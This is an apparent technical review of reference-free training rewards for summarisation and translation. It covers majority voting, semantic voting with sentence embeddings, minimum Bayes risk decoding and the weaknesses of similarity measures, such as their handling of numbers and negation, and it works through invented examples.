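# Agreement in Meaning as a Training Reward for Summarisation and Translation

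## Voting without exact matches

Developers usually train a language model to translate or summarise using examples written by people, such as a German sentence with its English translation or a news article with its summary. Researchers call the human-written translation or summary a reference. References cost money, and for many languages and subjects none exist. A line of research that began with arithmetic problems trains models without references. The model produces several outputs for the same input, a program measures how much they agree with one another, and training pushes the model towards the ones that agree most. In arithmetic, outputs agree when they give the same number. Two good translations of a sentence rarely use exactly the same words, so for translation and summarisation the program has to measure agreement in meaning.

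Most of the direct evidence on agreement in meaning as a training reward comes from two studies, one from 2025 and one from 2026. Both used open models (whose weights anyone can download) with up to about 8 billion parameters. The basic idea comes from older work on arithmetic, which covers more models.

### Majority voting

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Always taking the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, gives the same answer to a question on every run. If tokens are instead drawn at random in proportion to their probabilities, different runs give different outputs, each of which is called a sample.

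Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, put this variation to use. They prompted a model to write out its reasoning before its answer, drew 40 samples for each question, extracted the final answer from each and kept the answer that occurred most often. If $a_1, \dots, a_m$ are the extracted answers, the choice is

$$\arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a),$$

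where the term inside the sum is 1 when the two answers are equal and 0 when they differ. The paper's name for the procedure is self-consistency. It is majority voting in a loose sense, since the winner needs more votes than any rival and not more than half of them.

An example question in a later paper on self-training asks how much a family spends if it orders a 10-dollar appetiser and four main courses at 20 dollars each, then tips 20 percent. If a model answers eight times, five samples might end in 108, which is correct, two in 96 because they leave out the appetiser, and one in 90 because it omits the tip. The vote then selects 108. Wang and colleagues expected this pattern to be common because many lines of reasoning lead to the correct number, while faulty ones are less likely to end at the same wrong number. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, voting raised the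 accuracy of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, from 56.5 to 74.4 percent without changing the model.

### The vote as a training signal

If the majority answer is usually better than a single sample, a developer can train on it. In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022) drew 32 samples per training question from PaLM, kept every piece of reasoning that ended in the majority answer, and trained the model to reproduce that reasoning. In the restaurant example, they would keep five samples and discard three. Accuracy on GSM8K, measured with voting both before and after training, rose from 74.4 to 82.1 percent. The procedure does not check whether the majority is right, but Huang and colleagues found that answers with a larger share of the samples were more often correct, so wrong majorities tended to be small and added few examples to the training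 set.

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turned the vote into a reward for reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, receives a number for each, and becomes more likely to produce those with high numbers. The name stands for test-time reinforcement learning, because the model trains on the test questions themselves, without their answers. Each sample gets a reward of 1 if its answer equals the majority answer and 0 otherwise. The five samples ending in 108 get 1 and the other three get 0. The model changes a little, and the next vote uses samples from the changed model. On AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9 to 40.2 percent. On several benchmarks, a single answer from the trained model was right more often, on average, than the majority vote of the original model, so the model had learned more than to reproduce its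 original majority answers. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes nearly the same training loop.

Zuo and colleagues mainly used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), one of two training algorithms that recur in this work, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO takes each sample's reward, subtracts the average reward of all samples for the same input, and usually divides the result by the standard deviation of those rewards. In the example, the average is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. Each sample that answered 108 therefore gets roughly +0.77 and becomes more likely, while those that answered 96 or 90 get roughly −1.29 and become less likely.

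*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which needs no reinforcement learning and trains a model on pairs of outputs in which the developer prefers one to the other. The loss raises the probability of the preferred output relative to the other, measured against a fixed copy of the model from before training. A vote can supply the pair, for instance with a sample ending in 108 preferred to the one ending in 90.

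Rewards based on a majority vote can be mostly correct even when the majority answer is wrong, provided the errors scatter. Suppose two of the eight samples end in 96 and the other six in six different wrong numbers. The majority answer, 96, is wrong, so two samples earn a reward they do not deserve. The other six earn 0, as they would if they were scored against the true answer, so six of the eight rewards are correct. Zuo and colleagues observed this on AIME 2024, where the majority answer was right for only 37 percent of the questions at the start of training, yet 92 percent of the rewards were correct. The base model's most frequent answer accounted for only 16.6 percent of its outputs.

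The protection disappears when errors cluster. If five of the eight samples had agreed on 96, all five would have earned a reward, and the model would have given that answer more often in the next round. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, call this "false-popular mode collapse" and report that the share of questions with a wrong majority rises sharply with difficulty. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, split the vote's error into chance variation from a small sample and a bias that would remain however many samples the model drew. They note that nobody can generally identify the bias without outside supervision. The same argument applies to text, since a model that habitually misreads an idiom will misread it in most of its samples.

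### Paraphrases split the vote

All these methods have to decide whether two answers are equal. A program can do this for numbers and multiple-choice letters by comparing characters, but not for translations. *Semantic Voting* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the German phrase "Facepalm und im Boden versinken", which expresses acute embarrassment (covering one's face and wishing to sink into the ground). The paper prints five samples from a model, no two of which match exactly. One reads "Facepalm and sink to the ground". Another is the same except that it has "into" instead of "to", and a third also has "into" but begins with "Flop" instead of "Facepalm". The remaining two are "Facepalm und im Boden sinken", which is still German, and the single word "Facepalm".

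A reader sees at once that the versions with "to" and "into" mean nearly the same thing, that "Flop" is a mistake, that the German sample is not a translation, and that the single-word sample omits half the phrase. Counting identical strings reveals none of this. All five strings differ, so each gets one vote and the result is a five-way tie.

Training on such a tie would be harmful. Zuo and colleagues' published reward code picks the most common answer with a standard Python counter, which breaks ties in favour of the answer that came first. It would give a reward of 1 to the first of these strings, which might be the German one, and 0 to the rest. GRPO would then push the model towards an arbitrary output and away from its paraphrases. Removing punctuation and capital letters first would not help, because the words differ. Exact matches are even rarer in longer texts. Jiang and colleagues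 ask their models for news summaries of three sentences and about 50 words, and two independent samples of that length will hardly ever match.

Wang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that their method applies only where the final answer comes from a fixed set, and that extending it to open text would require a good measure of consistency between two outputs.

### Comparing a text with a reference

Researchers in translation and summarisation have long needed measures that compare texts with different wording, though mostly to grade a system's output against a reference. The studies of agreement as a reward use these measures to check whether training has helped.

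BLEU, the oldest measure in common use for translation, calculates what share of an output's words and short word sequences (up to four words) also occur in the reference, with a penalty for outputs that are too short. ROUGE-L, a measure for summaries, uses the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. Neither gives credit for synonyms. Suppose the reference for the German phrase were "Facepalm and sink into the ground". The sample with "to the ground" and the sample with "Flop" each share five of its six words, so ROUGE-L gives them the same score. BLEU gives the "Flop" sample a higher score because it contains four of the reference's two-word sequences, while the better translation contains three.

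Trained scorers are designed to judge meaning rather than wording. BLEURT is a neural network trained on human ratings to predict how well an output conveys the meaning of the reference. COMET does the same for translations and usually takes the source text as input too. Google's MetricX is also trained on human ratings, including ratings by professionals who mark each error in a translation and its severity. *MetricX-24* (Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that works with or without a reference. Scoring a translation without a reference, using only the source and the translation, is called quality estimation. MetricX-24 scores range from 0 (best) to 25.

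Such scorers also miss some errors. Juraska and colleagues tested whether MetricX ranks a translation above a copy of it with words or a sentence missing, which is the fault in the bare "Facepalm". The previous version, given a reference, ranked about 58 percent of the pairs correctly. The main new version, trained on artificial examples of the fault, ranked 96 percent correctly.

Jiang and colleagues use MetricX without a reference and turn its error score around, so that higher is better:

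$$\text{n-MQM} = \frac{1}{1 + \text{error}}.$$

Their tables evidently print this value times 100, so a printed 20 means an error score of about 4, and a printed 10 means about 9. A flawless translation would get 100 and the worst possible one just under 4. Equal gains in the printed score do not mean equal reductions in error. A step from 10 to 11 removes about 0.9 points of error, while a step from 20 to 21 removes only about 0.24.

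### Sentence embeddings and cosine similarity

During training without references, BLEU and BLEURT have nothing to compare an output with. Jiang and colleagues tested their method against two other signals that need no references. In self-judging, the model grades its own outputs, here on a five-point scale, and then trains on the grades. Entropy minimisation rewards outputs that the model produced with confidence. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens, and it is low when one token has nearly all the probability.

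Their objection to both is that the model under training judges its own samples. An overconfident model will confirm its own mistakes, a small model may grade badly, and grading requires another run of the model for every sample. They instead use a separate, much smaller model to compare the samples. This addresses the extra compute better than the bias, because the samples still come from the model under training, and a mistake that most of them share will still count as agreement.

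The small model produces sentence embeddings, which are vectors (lists of numbers) assigned so that texts with similar meanings get vectors with similar directions. Ordinary language models do not produce such embeddings by default. *Sentence-BERT* (2019) notes that BERT, a widely used network for analysing text, computes no independent vector for a sentence, and obtains useful ones by further training.

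*SimCSE* (Gao, Yao and Chen, 2021) introduced the embedding model that semantic voting mainly uses. For each sentence in a batch, the network learns to pick out another that follows logically from it, and the wrong choices include one that contradicts it. Training moves the vectors of matching sentences closer together and the rest further apart. On seven standard tests of how well similarity scores match human judgements, the vectors had an average rank correlation of 81.6 out of 100, which is good but leaves room for error. Because a sentence that follows from another often contains less information, the training may also teach the network to place a text close to a shorter one that omits some of its content.

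To compare two vectors $u$ and $v$, one takes the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\| \, \|v\|}.$$

The numerator is the sum of the products of corresponding entries, and the denominator is the product of the vectors' lengths. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but this example uses invented vectors with two. "Facepalm and sink to the ground" has the vector (3, 4), "Facepalm and sink into the ground" has (4, 3), and the sample that stayed in German has (4, −3). Each vector has length 5. The two English versions have a cosine similarity of (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96. The German text scores (12 − 12)/25 = 0 against the version with "to" and (16 − 9)/25 = 0.28 against the version with "into".

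Exact matching would have treated the three samples as different strings. The cosine similarity is close to 1 between the two English paraphrases and low between the German text and either paraphrase. A sample's average similarity to the other samples can replace its vote count.

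## Scoring samples by agreement in meaning

Suppose a model has produced $N$ samples $a_1, \dots, a_N$ for one input, and $f(a_j, a_k)$ is the similarity between two of them. Jiang and colleagues add up a sample's similarities to all the other samples and divide by the number of samples:

$$S(a_j) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k \neq j} f(a_j, a_k).$$

Each sample is compared with a pool of texts, here the model's own samples for the same input. In semantic voting, $f$ compares two texts by the cosine similarity of their sentence embeddings. The result of these comparisons is the sample's consensus score.

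The sum has $N - 1$ terms and the divisor is $N$, so the score cannot reach 1. Five identical samples would score 0.8 each, and 64 identical samples (the number Jiang and colleagues draw) would score 0.984 each. Dividing by $N - 1$ would give a true average but leave the ranking unchanged, because it would multiply every score for the input by the same factor. Including each sample's comparison with itself would not change the ranking either, because every text has a cosine similarity of 1 to itself, so all the scores would rise by $1/N$.

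The scores are meant for ranking samples of the same input. Samples for a short sentence with one obvious translation closely resemble one another and score high, while samples for a sentence with many good translations score lower, even if they are just as good.

### Majority voting as a special case

Let $f$ be 1 when two answers are identical and 0 otherwise. If $n$ samples share an answer, each matches $n - 1$ others and scores $(n - 1)/N$, so the majority answer scores highest. In the restaurant problem with eight samples, the five that end in 108 score 4/8 each, the two that end in 96 score 1/8 each, and the one that ends in 90 scores 0.

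With this choice of $f$, the five translations of "Facepalm und im Boden versinken" remain tied at 0. A similarity that can take values between 0 and 1 breaks the tie, because a sample gets partial credit for every text that resembles it.

### An example with five translations

The sentences and similarities in this example are invented. A model samples five translations of a German sentence meaning "A factory delivered 40 buses in March." Three are correct, one is fluent but has the wrong number, and one is unrelated to the German sentence.

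| Sample | Text | Similarity to $a_1$ | to $a_2$ | to $a_3$ | to $a_4$ | to $a_5$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | The factory delivered 40 buses in March. | – | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.602 |
| $a_2$ | In March the factory supplied 40 buses. | 0.92 | – | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.586 |
| $a_3$ | The plant shipped 40 buses in March. | 0.90 | 0.86 | – | 0.84 | 0.30 | 0.580 |
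| $a_4$ | The factory handed over 14 buses in March. | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.84 | – | 0.30 | 0.576 |
| $a_5$ | Please find the timetable below. | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | – | 0.240 |

For $a_1$, the sum is 0.92 + 0.90 + 0.89 + 0.30 = 3.01, and dividing by 5 gives 0.602. The correct translations rank highest and the irrelevant sentence lowest, as they should. But the translation with 14 buses scores only 0.004 less than the lowest correct one, while the irrelevant sentence scores 0.336 less than the translation with 14 buses. The translation with 14 buses is therefore above the average of the five scores, 0.517, so a method that rewards above-average samples, as GRPO does, would make the wrong number more likely.

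The gap of 0.004 is also fragile. If the embedding model had placed the translation with 14 buses just 0.02 closer to each of the three correct ones, that translation would have scored 0.588, and "The plant shipped 40 buses in March" would have ranked below it at 0.584. An embedding model whose similarities agree only imperfectly with human judgements could plausibly make errors of that size.

Repeated samples also affect which translation wins. Suppose the model had produced the sentence with 14 buses twice, for a total of six samples. That sentence would win a count of identical strings, since it appears twice and each of the others appears once. The consensus score would still be higher for "The factory delivered 40 buses in March", by 0.650 to 0.647, because the correct versions are similar in meaning despite their different wording. With a third copy of the wrong sentence, the seven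 samples would include three correct translations and three incorrect ones. The wrong sentence would then win by 0.697 to 0.684, because identical texts get full credit for similarity and paraphrases get slightly less. Measuring similarity in meaning reduces the advantage of exact repetition but does not remove it.

### The sample nearest the average

When $f$ is cosine similarity, the score has a simple geometric meaning. Let $e_j$ be the embedding of sample $a_j$ after scaling it to length 1, which does not change its direction. The cosine similarity between two samples is then just the product $e_j \cdot e_k$. Let $m$ be the mean of all $N$ vectors:

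$$m = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} e_k.$$

Adding the missing comparison of the sample with itself, which equals 1, and subtracting it again gives

$$S(a_j) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} e_j \cdot e_k - \frac{1}{N} = e_j \cdot m - \frac{1}{N}.$$

The term $1/N$ is the same for every sample. The product $e_j \cdot m$ equals the length of $m$, which is also the same for every sample, times the cosine of the angle between $e_j$ and $m$. The ranking therefore depends only on this angle, and the highest-scoring sample is the one whose vector is closest in direction to the average.

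The three invented vectors from the earlier cosine similarity example show how this works. Scaled to length 1, they are (0.6, 0.8) for the version with "to the ground", (0.8, 0.6) for the version with "into the ground" and (0.8, −0.6) for the sample that stayed in German. Their mean is roughly (0.733, 0.267). Taking the dot product of each vector with the mean and subtracting one third gives scores of 0.320, 0.413 and 0.093. Calculating the scores directly gives the same results. For example, the version with "into the ground" has similarities of 0.96 and 0.28 to the other two, and their sum, 1.24, divided by 3 is 0.413.

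The German sample, which is not a translation at all, comes last but decides the order of the other two. Their similarity to each other counts equally towards both scores, so the version with "into" beats the version with "to" only because its invented vector happens to lie closer to the German one. This is why Jiang and colleagues remove outliers before they calculate the scores.

The identity also means that scoring takes little computation. The embedding model runs once per sample, and a program then averages the vectors and takes the dot product of each one with the average, so the work grows in proportion to the number of samples. Even without the identity, comparing all 2,016 pairs among 64 samples would take only simple arithmetic on the existing vectors.

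The amount of computation grows much faster with the number of samples if the similarity measure is a cross-encoder, a network that takes two texts together and returns a single number. A cross-encoder produces no separate vector for each text, so there are no vectors to average and the network has to run on every pair. For 64 samples, that means 2,016 runs if the order of the two texts does not matter and 4,032 if it does. Doubling the number of samples roughly quadruples the number of runs. BLEURT also takes both texts as input and has the same disadvantage.

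*Linear-time Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding with Reference Aggregation* (2024) extends the shortcut to other measures whose features can be averaged. For COMET, the method averages the sentence embeddings of the pool and scores each candidate once against that average. For chrF, which is based on short character sequences, it averages the counts of those sequences. These scores are approximations, because scoring a candidate against averaged features generally gives a different result from averaging its scores against the separate texts. With cosine similarity, both approaches give the same ranking.

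### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

Choosing the candidate that is most similar to the other likely outputs is an old method in translation, where its name is minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding. Decoding means turning a model's probabilities into an output, and Bayes risk is the error one should expect if the model's probabilities are right. Researchers in speech recognition and parsing took up the method in the 1990s. For an input $x$, it selects the candidate

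$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{h} \sum_{y} p(y \mid x)\, u(y, h),$$

where $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to output $y$, and $u(y, h)$ measures how good $h$ would be if $y$ were the correct answer. Nobody can add up the sum over all possible texts. If one instead draws $N$ samples from the model, probable texts turn up more often, and a plain average over the samples estimates the sum. With cosine similarity as $u$, this average is the consensus score plus $1/N$.

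*Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding for Statistical Machine Translation* (Kumar and Byrne, 2004) applied the rule to Chinese-to-English translation and called the selected translation a consensus translation. The system listed its 1,000 best translations of each sentence, rather than drawing random samples, and weighted each one by its probability. Using BLEU to measure similarity raised the BLEU score against human references from 31.2 to 31.5, a gain no larger than the reported margin of error. Selecting by a measure of grammatical structure improved the score on that measure but lowered BLEU to 30.7. In most cases, the best way to raise a given score was to select by the same measure.

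Kumar and Byrne also showed that when only exact matches count, a candidate's expected similarity is its own probability, so MBR decoding returns the most probable translation. They considered this standard too harsh, because a good translation that differs from the correct one by a word gets the same penalty as a bad one. The same reasoning links majority voting to probability, because the share of samples with a given answer estimates the probability that the model gives to that answer.

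Later work drew both the candidates and the pool at random from the model. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, trained neural models to translate English to and from German, Nepali and Sinhala. (MAP decoding is the usual practice of looking for the single most probable translation.) They drew 1,000 samples for each test sentence. Depending on the language pair and direction, all 1,000 were different for 42 to 87 percent of the sentences, so they could not have chosen a translation for those sentences by counting identical strings. An empty translation typically appeared about once in 1,000 draws, as often as most of the good ones, but a similarity score ranks it near the bottom because it resembles none of the others.

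They then chose among 30 samples per sentence, using METEOR, a word-matching measure, to score similarity. For Nepali and Sinhala, which have little training data, the translations chosen by MBR decoding had an average METEOR score of 26.0 against the human references. A random sample scored 21.8, and beam search, the standard way to look for a high-probability translation, scored 24.3. For German, which had far more training data, MBR decoding scored 34.4, compared with 23.6 for a random sample and 37.1 for beam search. These comparisons favour MBR because METEOR was used both to select the translations and to grade them. Choosing the best of the 30 samples by comparing them with the human reference would have scored 28.9 for Nepali and Sinhala and 38.3 for German, so choosing by agreement achieved much of the possible improvement.

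In a later paper, *Sampling-Based Approximations to Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, Eikema and Aziz (2021) found that translation quality kept rising as they increased the number of samples from 30 to 405. It rose on BLEU as well as on the measure they had used for selection, which makes it less likely that they were only exploiting a weakness of one measure. They also separated the candidates from the pool of samples used to score them. Comparing 1,005 candidates with a pool of 100 samples takes 100,500 comparisons, fewer than the 164,025 needed to compare 405 samples with one another, and it gave better translations on the selection measure for all three language pairs they tested.

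The same paper found that the average over the pool estimates the expected similarity correctly only if the pool is sampled directly from the model's probabilities. Sampling methods that leave out improbable tokens distort the estimate. Jiang and colleagues use such a method, which also favours probable tokens. Their consensus score therefore measures agreement with the model's most likely outputs and gives rare outputs less weight than the model's probabilities would.

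Bertsch, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *It's MBR All the Way Down*, showed that several apparently separate methods follow the same rule. One is the self-consistency method of Wang and colleagues, which is MBR decoding with exact match of the final answer as the similarity. Another is range voting, an election system in which voters mark every candidate and the highest average wins. Semantic voting fits that description well, with the samples as both voters and candidates. Bertsch and colleagues argue that once self-consistency is understood as MBR decoding, it is trivial to extend to open text by replacing exact match with another measure.

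Even the combination with sentence embeddings had a precedent. According to Bertsch and colleagues, Hayato Kobayashi proposed in 2018 that several summarisation models each write a summary, and that the one whose embedding was most similar on average to the rest be kept. He described this as finding the region where the outputs are densest and did not mention MBR.

Bertsch and colleagues' tests included summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, a collection that Jiang and colleagues also use. Greedy decoding reached a ROUGE-L score of 30.9, while MBR decoding with 30 candidates and a separate pool of 30 samples reached 32.0 to 32.1, depending on the similarity measure. Bertsch and colleagues also warn that the method has the same faults as the measure it uses. MBR decoding with BLEU is biased towards shorter sentences, and earlier research found that MBR decoding with COMET, which is not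 sensitive enough to errors in names and numbers, produces more of them. The invented translation with 14 buses contains such an error.

### From choosing an output to training the model

MBR decoding leaves the model unchanged and requires drawing many samples for every new input, comparing them and discarding all but one. In the later experiments of Eikema and Aziz, drawing 100 samples took about 60 percent of the translation time, and comparing them took most of the rest. Using the consensus score as a reward moves this work into training. The model learns to favour outputs that would have scored highest in the comparison, so after training it needs to produce only one output per input.

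The second main study of agreement as a reward builds explicitly on MBR decoding. In *Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2026) use GRPO and reward each sample by its average similarity to the samples in its group, whereas Jiang and colleagues mainly use the scores to pick pairs for DPO. Earlier researchers had already trained models to imitate the choices of MBR decoding, but Ichihara and colleagues point out that this work typically relied on human references or on labels from another model. Their method needs only the samples and a similarity measure, for which they use BLEURT. Their formula also compares each sample with itself. This is harmless with cosine similarity, which gives every text the same score against itself, but BLEURT may not, so the extra term could slightly favour some samples.

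A mistake is more serious in training than in decoding. If MBR decoding selects the sentence with 14 buses, one reader gets a wrong number, and the next input is unaffected. If training rewards that sentence, the model's probabilities change, which can affect its translations of other sentences. When training draws new samples from the changed model, as GRPO does, the pool changes too, so later samples are compared with texts that earlier rewards helped produce.

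### The missing source text

The formula for the consensus score does not include the source text. The same five samples would therefore receive the same scores if they had come from a different German sentence. The source affects the result only through what the model samples, so the method depends on the model processing the source well enough for correct content to recur across its samples. Five summaries that all omit an article's main finding can agree with one another as closely as five that include it.

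This follows from the choice of $f$, and MBR decoding does not require it. Kumar and Byrne tried a measure that compares two translations through their links to the words and grammar of the Chinese source. In their example, one translation says that Guangdong "exported" high-tech products, while the other refers to "Guangdong's" high-tech products and has no verb. Both score 26.4 BLEU against the human reference, but the measure that uses the source gives the version with the verb an error rate of 65 percent and the other 92 percent. COMET also takes the source as an input, but Ichihara and colleagues use it only to evaluate the trained model. The similarity measures that supply the reward, SimCSE embeddings for Jiang and colleagues and BLEURT for Ichihara and colleagues, compare outputs with each other without using the source text.

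## Choosing the similarity measure and filtering outliers

A developer can measure similarity for the consensus score by counting shared words, comparing sentence embeddings, running a network on both texts at once, or using the internal states of the model being trained. Only differences between texts that change the measured similarity can affect the reward.

### Word overlap, cross-encoders and trained metrics

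Word overlap takes the least compute because it needs no neural network, and anyone can check why two texts got a certain score. But it treats every changed word alike. Suppose the original sentence is "The patient received 5 mg of the drug daily" (an invented example). One sample repeats it with 50 mg instead of 5 mg, and another reads "Each day the patient took 5 mg of the medicine." The sample with 50 mg shares eight of nine words with the original, so its ROUGE-L score is 0.89. The paraphrase has ten words and shares six with the original in the same order, so it scores 0.63. If most samples use the original wording, the sample with the tenfold overdose will score higher than the correct paraphrase.

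A cross-encoder can in principle do better because it processes both texts together and can compare the dose in one with the dose in the other. An embedding model compresses each text into a vector before the comparison, so a detail missing from the vector cannot affect the result.

BLEURT has the further advantage of being trained on human ratings. But with 32 samples per input, the formula that Ichihara and colleagues use requires running the network 1,024 times. BLEURT was also trained to compare a text with a human-written reference, whereas here both texts come from the model, and the one used as the reference may be wrong. Ichihara and colleagues warn that if the measure departs from human judgement, training may pass the measure's faults on to the model.

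### A comparison on four translation sets

Jiang and colleagues tested how much the similarity measure matters by changing only that part of semantic voting. They trained two small models, Alibaba's Qwen-1.5B and Meta's Llama-1B, to translate German, French, Russian and Spanish into English. Besides SimCSE, they tried the English embedding model BGE-en, its multilingual relative BGE-M3, the text-analysis network DeBERTa-v3 and a small cross-encoder. The table shows averages over the four languages, and higher is better in every column.

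| Similarity measure | Qwen-1.5B, BLEU | Qwen-1.5B, n-MQM | Llama-1B, BLEU | Llama-1B, n-MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 15.12 | 16.63 | 3.60 | 8.90 |
| SimCSE | 18.44 | 19.71 | 5.13 | 9.70 |
| BGE-en | 18.11 | 19.44 | 4.76 | 9.54 |
| BGE-M3 | 17.80 | 19.26 | 4.62 | 9.37 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 18.50 | 19.70 | 3.54 | 8.76 |
| Cross-encoder | 18.31 | 19.66 | 3.83 | 8.99 |

The choice of similarity measure hardly matters for Qwen-1.5B, where every measure raised BLEU by 2.7 to 3.4 points. For Llama-1B, it determines whether training helps. SimCSE added 1.5 points, while DeBERTa-v3 left the model slightly worse. Jiang and colleagues suspect that Llama-1B's samples are more scattered, which makes the ranking depend more on the embedding model. That is plausible, because when most samples are decent and alike, almost any measure will pick a decent one.

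The table gives one result per setting with no estimate of run-to-run variation, so differences of a few tenths may be chance. The Llama-1B translations were poor under every measure, with an error score of about 9.3 at best, compared with about 4.1 for Qwen-1.5B.

Two of the weaker results for Llama-1B may be due more to the particular networks than to the type of measure. For DeBERTa-v3, Jiang and colleagues cite a paper that describes a general-purpose network, and they do not specify any further training on sentence pairs. Without that training, such a network need not place sentences with similar meanings close together. Their cross-encoder is named after MS MARCO, a collection of search queries and passages. A network trained on this collection learns to judge whether a passage is relevant to a query, not whether two translations mean the same thing. Jiang and colleagues conclude that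 cross-encoders perform about as well as embeddings, but their figures support this only for Qwen-1.5B. A cross-encoder trained to recognise paraphrases might do better than either.

BGE-M3 gave no advantage for translation into English. This is unsurprising, since the score never compares a translation with its source and nearly all the samples should be in English. A multilingual model might even do harm. It is trained to place a German sentence near its English translation, so a sample left in German could get a high score. SimCSE was trained on English, so it is unsuitable for translation out of English, where the samples are in other languages. Jiang and colleagues used BGE-M3 for those experiments, and translation scores rose in all four languages for both models they trained. They tried no other embedding model in that direction, so it is unclear how much the choice matters there.

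### Differences that embeddings miss

Two sentences can share their subject and nearly all their words but still make incompatible claims. The pairs below are invented, but each contains an error that could appear in a translation or summary.

| What changes | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Number | The patient received 5 mg a day. | The patient received 50 mg a day. |
| Negation | The drug did not reduce mortality. | The drug did reduce mortality. |
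| Name | The court in Graz acquitted the mayor. | The court in Linz acquitted the mayor. |
| Who did what to whom | The bank sued the builder. | The builder sued the bank. |
| Missing condition | The plant will close if sales fall. | The plant will close. |

Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, tested 13 widely used embedding models on artificial financial texts and found that they generally struggled to capture numerical details. In their example, a company's market share grows by 2 percent in one sentence and by 20 percent in the other. Most tests of embedding models don't require precise understanding of numbers, so a good average on them, like SimCSE's, is weak evidence that a model can tell one dose from another.

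Negation causes a similar problem. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) calls it negation blindness and gives the example of "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white". *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) describes the consequence for agent systems, in which a language model carries out tasks in several steps. Some of these systems accept a text when its cosine similarity to another exceeds a threshold, so they can accept a text with the opposite meaning. SimCSE may be less prone to this than other embedding models because its training included contradictory sentences as wrong choices, though that training did not specifically target numbers or names.

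*Sentence Smith* (2025) can test for several of these faults separately. The method turns a sentence into a graph of its meaning, makes one change to the graph and generates a new sentence from the result. The change can negate the sentence, swap two participants (such as a snake and a tiger), remove a detail, or replace a word with its opposite or a more general term. Removing a detail breaks the paraphrase in the same way as dropping a condition. Using a more general term can make a true statement false, as when "penguins cannot fly" becomes "birds cannot fly". A developer could run such a test on sentences from the intended subject before using an embedding model as a reward.

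The version of SimCSE that Jiang and colleagues use has another problem with names. It converts all text to lower case, so "US" becomes identical to "us", and "Turkey" to "turkey".

Length makes all of these problems worse. An embedding has the same number of entries whether the text has ten words or four hundred, so a single wrong figure in a long text tends to have less influence on the vector. This version of SimCSE also builds on BERT, which accepts at most 512 tokens. Programs normally cut off the rest, so two long reports that differ only in their conclusions could get identical vectors. The limit hardly matters for single sentences or 50-word summaries. Jiang and colleagues consider cross-encoders promising for longer texts, though a cross-encoder with the same limit has to fit both texts into it.

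A blind spot in the similarity measure rewards errors when they go together with typical wording. For instance, a model may render a difficult sentence either in a smooth, common phrasing that drops a negation or in various awkward phrasings that keep it. The smooth version will be closer to the average, so training will make the missing negation more common. Without such a link between errors and wording, training would on average not change how often the errors occur. If a measure ignored numbers completely, a sample with the wrong dose would score exactly as well as the same sentence with the right one.

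### What a cosine similarity reflects

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck et al., 2024) raises a more basic objection to cosine similarity. It shows that the measure can give arbitrary results for learned vectors, because training may leave the vectors partly undetermined.

Their argument concerns models that learn two sets of vectors and predict something, such as how much a customer will like a film, from the dot product of one vector from each set. For example, two films might have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), and a customer might have (2, 3). The dot products are 5 and −1, and the cosine similarity between the films is 0. If we divide the second entry of every film vector by 10 and multiply the second entry of every customer vector by 10, the films become (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), and the customer becomes (2, 30). The dot products are still 5 and −1,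 so the model makes the same predictions, but the cosine similarity between the films is now 0.98. Scaling in the opposite direction would make it −0.98, again with the same predictions, so the predictions give no basis for choosing among the three values.

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) accepts the argument for models trained on dot products but rejects it as a general warning. The problem comes from training with one measure and comparing with another. If training keeps every vector at length 1, this freedom to rescale disappears and the cosine is well defined. The squared distance between two such vectors equals 2(1 − cosine similarity), so ranking by distance or by cosine gives the same order.

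SimCSE is trained using cosine similarity directly, so the objection is weak against semantic voting with SimCSE. Its vectors can still be inaccurate, because the cosine depends on which distinctions the network learned from its training data, and the problem with numbers remains.

### The model's own hidden states

For each token it writes, a language model computes a series of vectors called hidden states, the last of which determines the probabilities of the next token. *Silence the Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses these vectors in place of a separate embedding model. Its method, Latent-GRPO, rewards a sample when its final hidden state lies close to a common centre.

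For each question the model writes eight answers. The method takes the hidden state at the last token of each, scales it to length 1 and computes the average direction as a first estimate of the centre. It then gives each answer a weight

$$w_i \propto \exp\left(-\frac{d_i^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $d_i$ is the answer's distance from the current centre and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the eight distances. Distant answers get little weight. The method computes a new centre with these weights and repeats the step, five times in the experiments. Finally it rescales the distances so that the nearest answer gets a reward of 1 and the farthest gets 0.

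With the invented vectors for the "Facepalm" translations, a plain average gives the sample that stayed in German a weight of one third, which pulls the centre well away from the two English versions. After five rounds, the German sample's weight is about 3 percent, and the centre lies nearly midway between the English versions.

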